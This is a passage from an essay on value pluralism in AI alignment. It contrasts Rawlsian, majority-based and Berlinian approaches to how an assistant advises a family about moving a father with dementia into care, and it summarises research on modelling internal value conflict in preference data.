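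This argument is strongest when an AI system helps to exercise public power, for example by deciding who receives a disability payment. It is weaker for private advice, because Rawls's duty concerns what he called citizens' "coercive political power", and a friend who says that either choice involves a loss is not coercing anybody. One company's assistant may advise more people than any friend could, and its habits may spread among them, but users can still ignore its advice in a way they cannot ignore a law.

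The argument also does not support counting opinions, since Rawls and Larmore were writing about disagreement among people who reason in good faith. A designer who follows Rawls has to separate reasonable views from unreasonable ones, which she cannot do just by surveying more people.

*Modular Pluralism* shows the difficulty in practice. Its researchers trained six small language models, each on news or social media posts from the left, centre or right. The small models comment on a question, and a large one combines their comments into an answer. Anyone can add a new community by training another small model on its writings. The researchers recognise that hateful fringe groups might want to be represented too, and ask users of the system to make sure that nobody has engineered a small model for malicious purposes. That check excludes people with bad intentions, but a community that is sincere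 and wrong, such as the destroyers of blue, could still join if it had written enough posts to train a model.

Still, collecting many voices can be a good way to find values. The same researchers measured what share of the values listed for a situation in ValuePrism, the *Value Kaleidoscope* dataset, appeared in their system's answers. With the six political models, the share was 15% when the large model was LLaMA2-13B and 29% when it was ChatGPT. Adding models trained on descriptions of cultural norms from different continents raised these figures to 25% and 38%. Part of the gain may come from having more comments to summarise, and since GPT-4 wrote the list, the test measures agreement with GPT-4. But the result makes sense, because people who live differently notice different things worth caring about. Berlin himself learned that values conflict by reading Machiavelli, Vico and Herder,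 and he treated what he found in them as evidence of what human beings can value, regardless of how many people agreed.

The other objection to relying on disagreement is that it overlooks conflicts within one person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) works out how this omission affects the data. The paper states explicitly that it studies plurality within individuals, not across them, which makes it one of the few alignment papers to start from what Berlin told Henry Richardson was the real problem. It draws mainly on psychology, especially Philip Tetlock's work on people who reason from several core values at once.

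### A father who wants to stay at home

A woman writes to an AI assistant about her 84-year-old father, who has early dementia and has fallen twice this winter. He wants to stay in his own house. She and her two brothers think he should move to a care home, and she asks whether they are right.

A designer who relies on disagreement alone would survey how people answer such questions. Suppose nine in ten people, from all kinds of background, say that the father should move. Under the *Roadmap*'s definitions, an answer that an overwhelming majority agrees with counts as correct, so the assistant can simply say yes. The family agrees too, so there is no second perspective to present. If the designer also collects people's reasons, she may find that a quarter of respondents think people with dementia do not mind where they live. The father has said that he does mind, but a method that admits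 any widely held view would still include this one, perhaps with its percentage attached.

A designer who relied on Berlin would begin with what is at stake: the father's freedom to live as he chooses, his safety, and the lives of the children who look after him. The assistant would first check whether money or ingenuity could remove the conflict, since Berlin insisted that only some conflicts are inescapable. A fall alarm, a bed on the ground floor and a carer in the mornings might make the house safe enough. If not, the assistant could say that moving him may well be right, but it would add that he would lose something good care would not give back. It would not use fixed weights, because a man in the same condition who was lonely at home would lose less by moving.

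The two designers would also test their systems differently. The first would compare the assistant's answers with the range or frequency of people's answers. The second would take the cases where every rater agreed and check whether the assistant still mentioned what the agreed choice gives up. She would ask raters to choose the better answer and then write down what they regretted about it. Someone who thought pluralism only meant disagreement would have no reason to ask that second question.

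Flanigan and Si show what information is lost when raters aren't asked whether their priorities conflict. In their model, a person has several priorities whose weights add up to 1, and each priority favours one option by an amount between 0 and 1. For example, a rater judging whether someone should move to a care home or stay in their house might give safety and liberty a weight of 0.5 each. If safety favours the care home by 0.8 and liberty favours the house by 0.7, the evidence is 0.40 for moving and 0.35 for staying. The same rater might also have a faint preference, worth 0.05, for the family to visit on Saturday, with nothing favouring Sunday. The margin is 0.05 in both cases, but only the first involves a conflict between priorities.

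The difference between the two sides is 0.05 in both cases. A standard preference model reduces each comparison to a single difference in score, so it treats the two questions as identical. Flanigan and Si keep the two sides separate, much as *Value Kaleidoscope* kept separate totals for support and opposition, and look at the sum as well as the difference.

| Question | Evidence for | Evidence against | Difference | Sum | State |
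|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should he move? | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Conflict |
| Saturday, not Sunday? | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The person is indifferent if the sum falls below a threshold, and in conflict if the sum is above it but the difference is small in proportion to the sum. The table sets the threshold at 0.1 and requires a difference of at least a fifth of the sum for a clear decision, which is 0.15 in the father's case. If the care home becomes slightly safer, so that safety favours it by 0.9, the evidence is 0.45 against 0.35. The difference of 0.10 is still less than a fifth of 0.80, so she remains torn, as the violinist did when the orchestra offered her another £500.

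Berlin would not have accepted this as an account of value, because the weights put safety and liberty on one scale. Flanigan and Si use the weighted total to measure how much a learning system gets wrong, and they decline to claim that the rule with the highest total is the one a person most prefers.

They tested the consequences on simulated people. When simulated people who were torn had to choose, and did so by habit, by bias or at random, the learning system made large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. When they could report that they were undecided, the system needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences accurately, even if they did not say whether they were torn or merely indifferent. Real people may use this option less helpfully, for example to avoid thinking, but the result gives engineers a practical reason to offer it, independent of any philosophical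 one.

Flanigan and Si also identify priorities that concern the whole pattern of decisions, and show that some of these cannot be detected by comparing one case at a time. The daughter might choose the care home in each of a hundred cases like her father's and still object to an assistant that advised every family to move every parent. This problem, too, can arise with a single rater.

Their method does not require Berlin's thesis to be true. A Catholic who believes that all goods are united in God can report that she is torn, and so can a utilitarian who cannot tell which choice would make her father happier. A designer who takes Rawls seriously can therefore avoid both siding with the majority and teaching pluralism. The assistant can ask the daughter what matters to her here and whether any of those things conflict, then help her think about her answer.

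That approach has two weaknesses. First, people don't always describe their own values accurately. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* refers to research showing that physicians' stated priorities differ from those behind their clinical decisions. Second, the daughter may not be torn, since she and her brothers agree and are relieved. The person who stands to lose his home is not part of the conversation, and an assistant that only reflected her own concerns back to her would never mention him.

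The assistant could still mention the father without taking sides in philosophy. He wants to stay, and the move would take that from him. The Catholic and the utilitarian would both accept this as relevant, so an assistant can say it to anyone. It needs Berlin's view only if it adds that the loss will remain even if the move turns out well. A utilitarian would deny that anything is left to regret once the father is happier overall. For this family, an assistant that followed Rawls carefully would give nearly the same advice as one that followed Berlin, while one that counted opinions would have told them to move.
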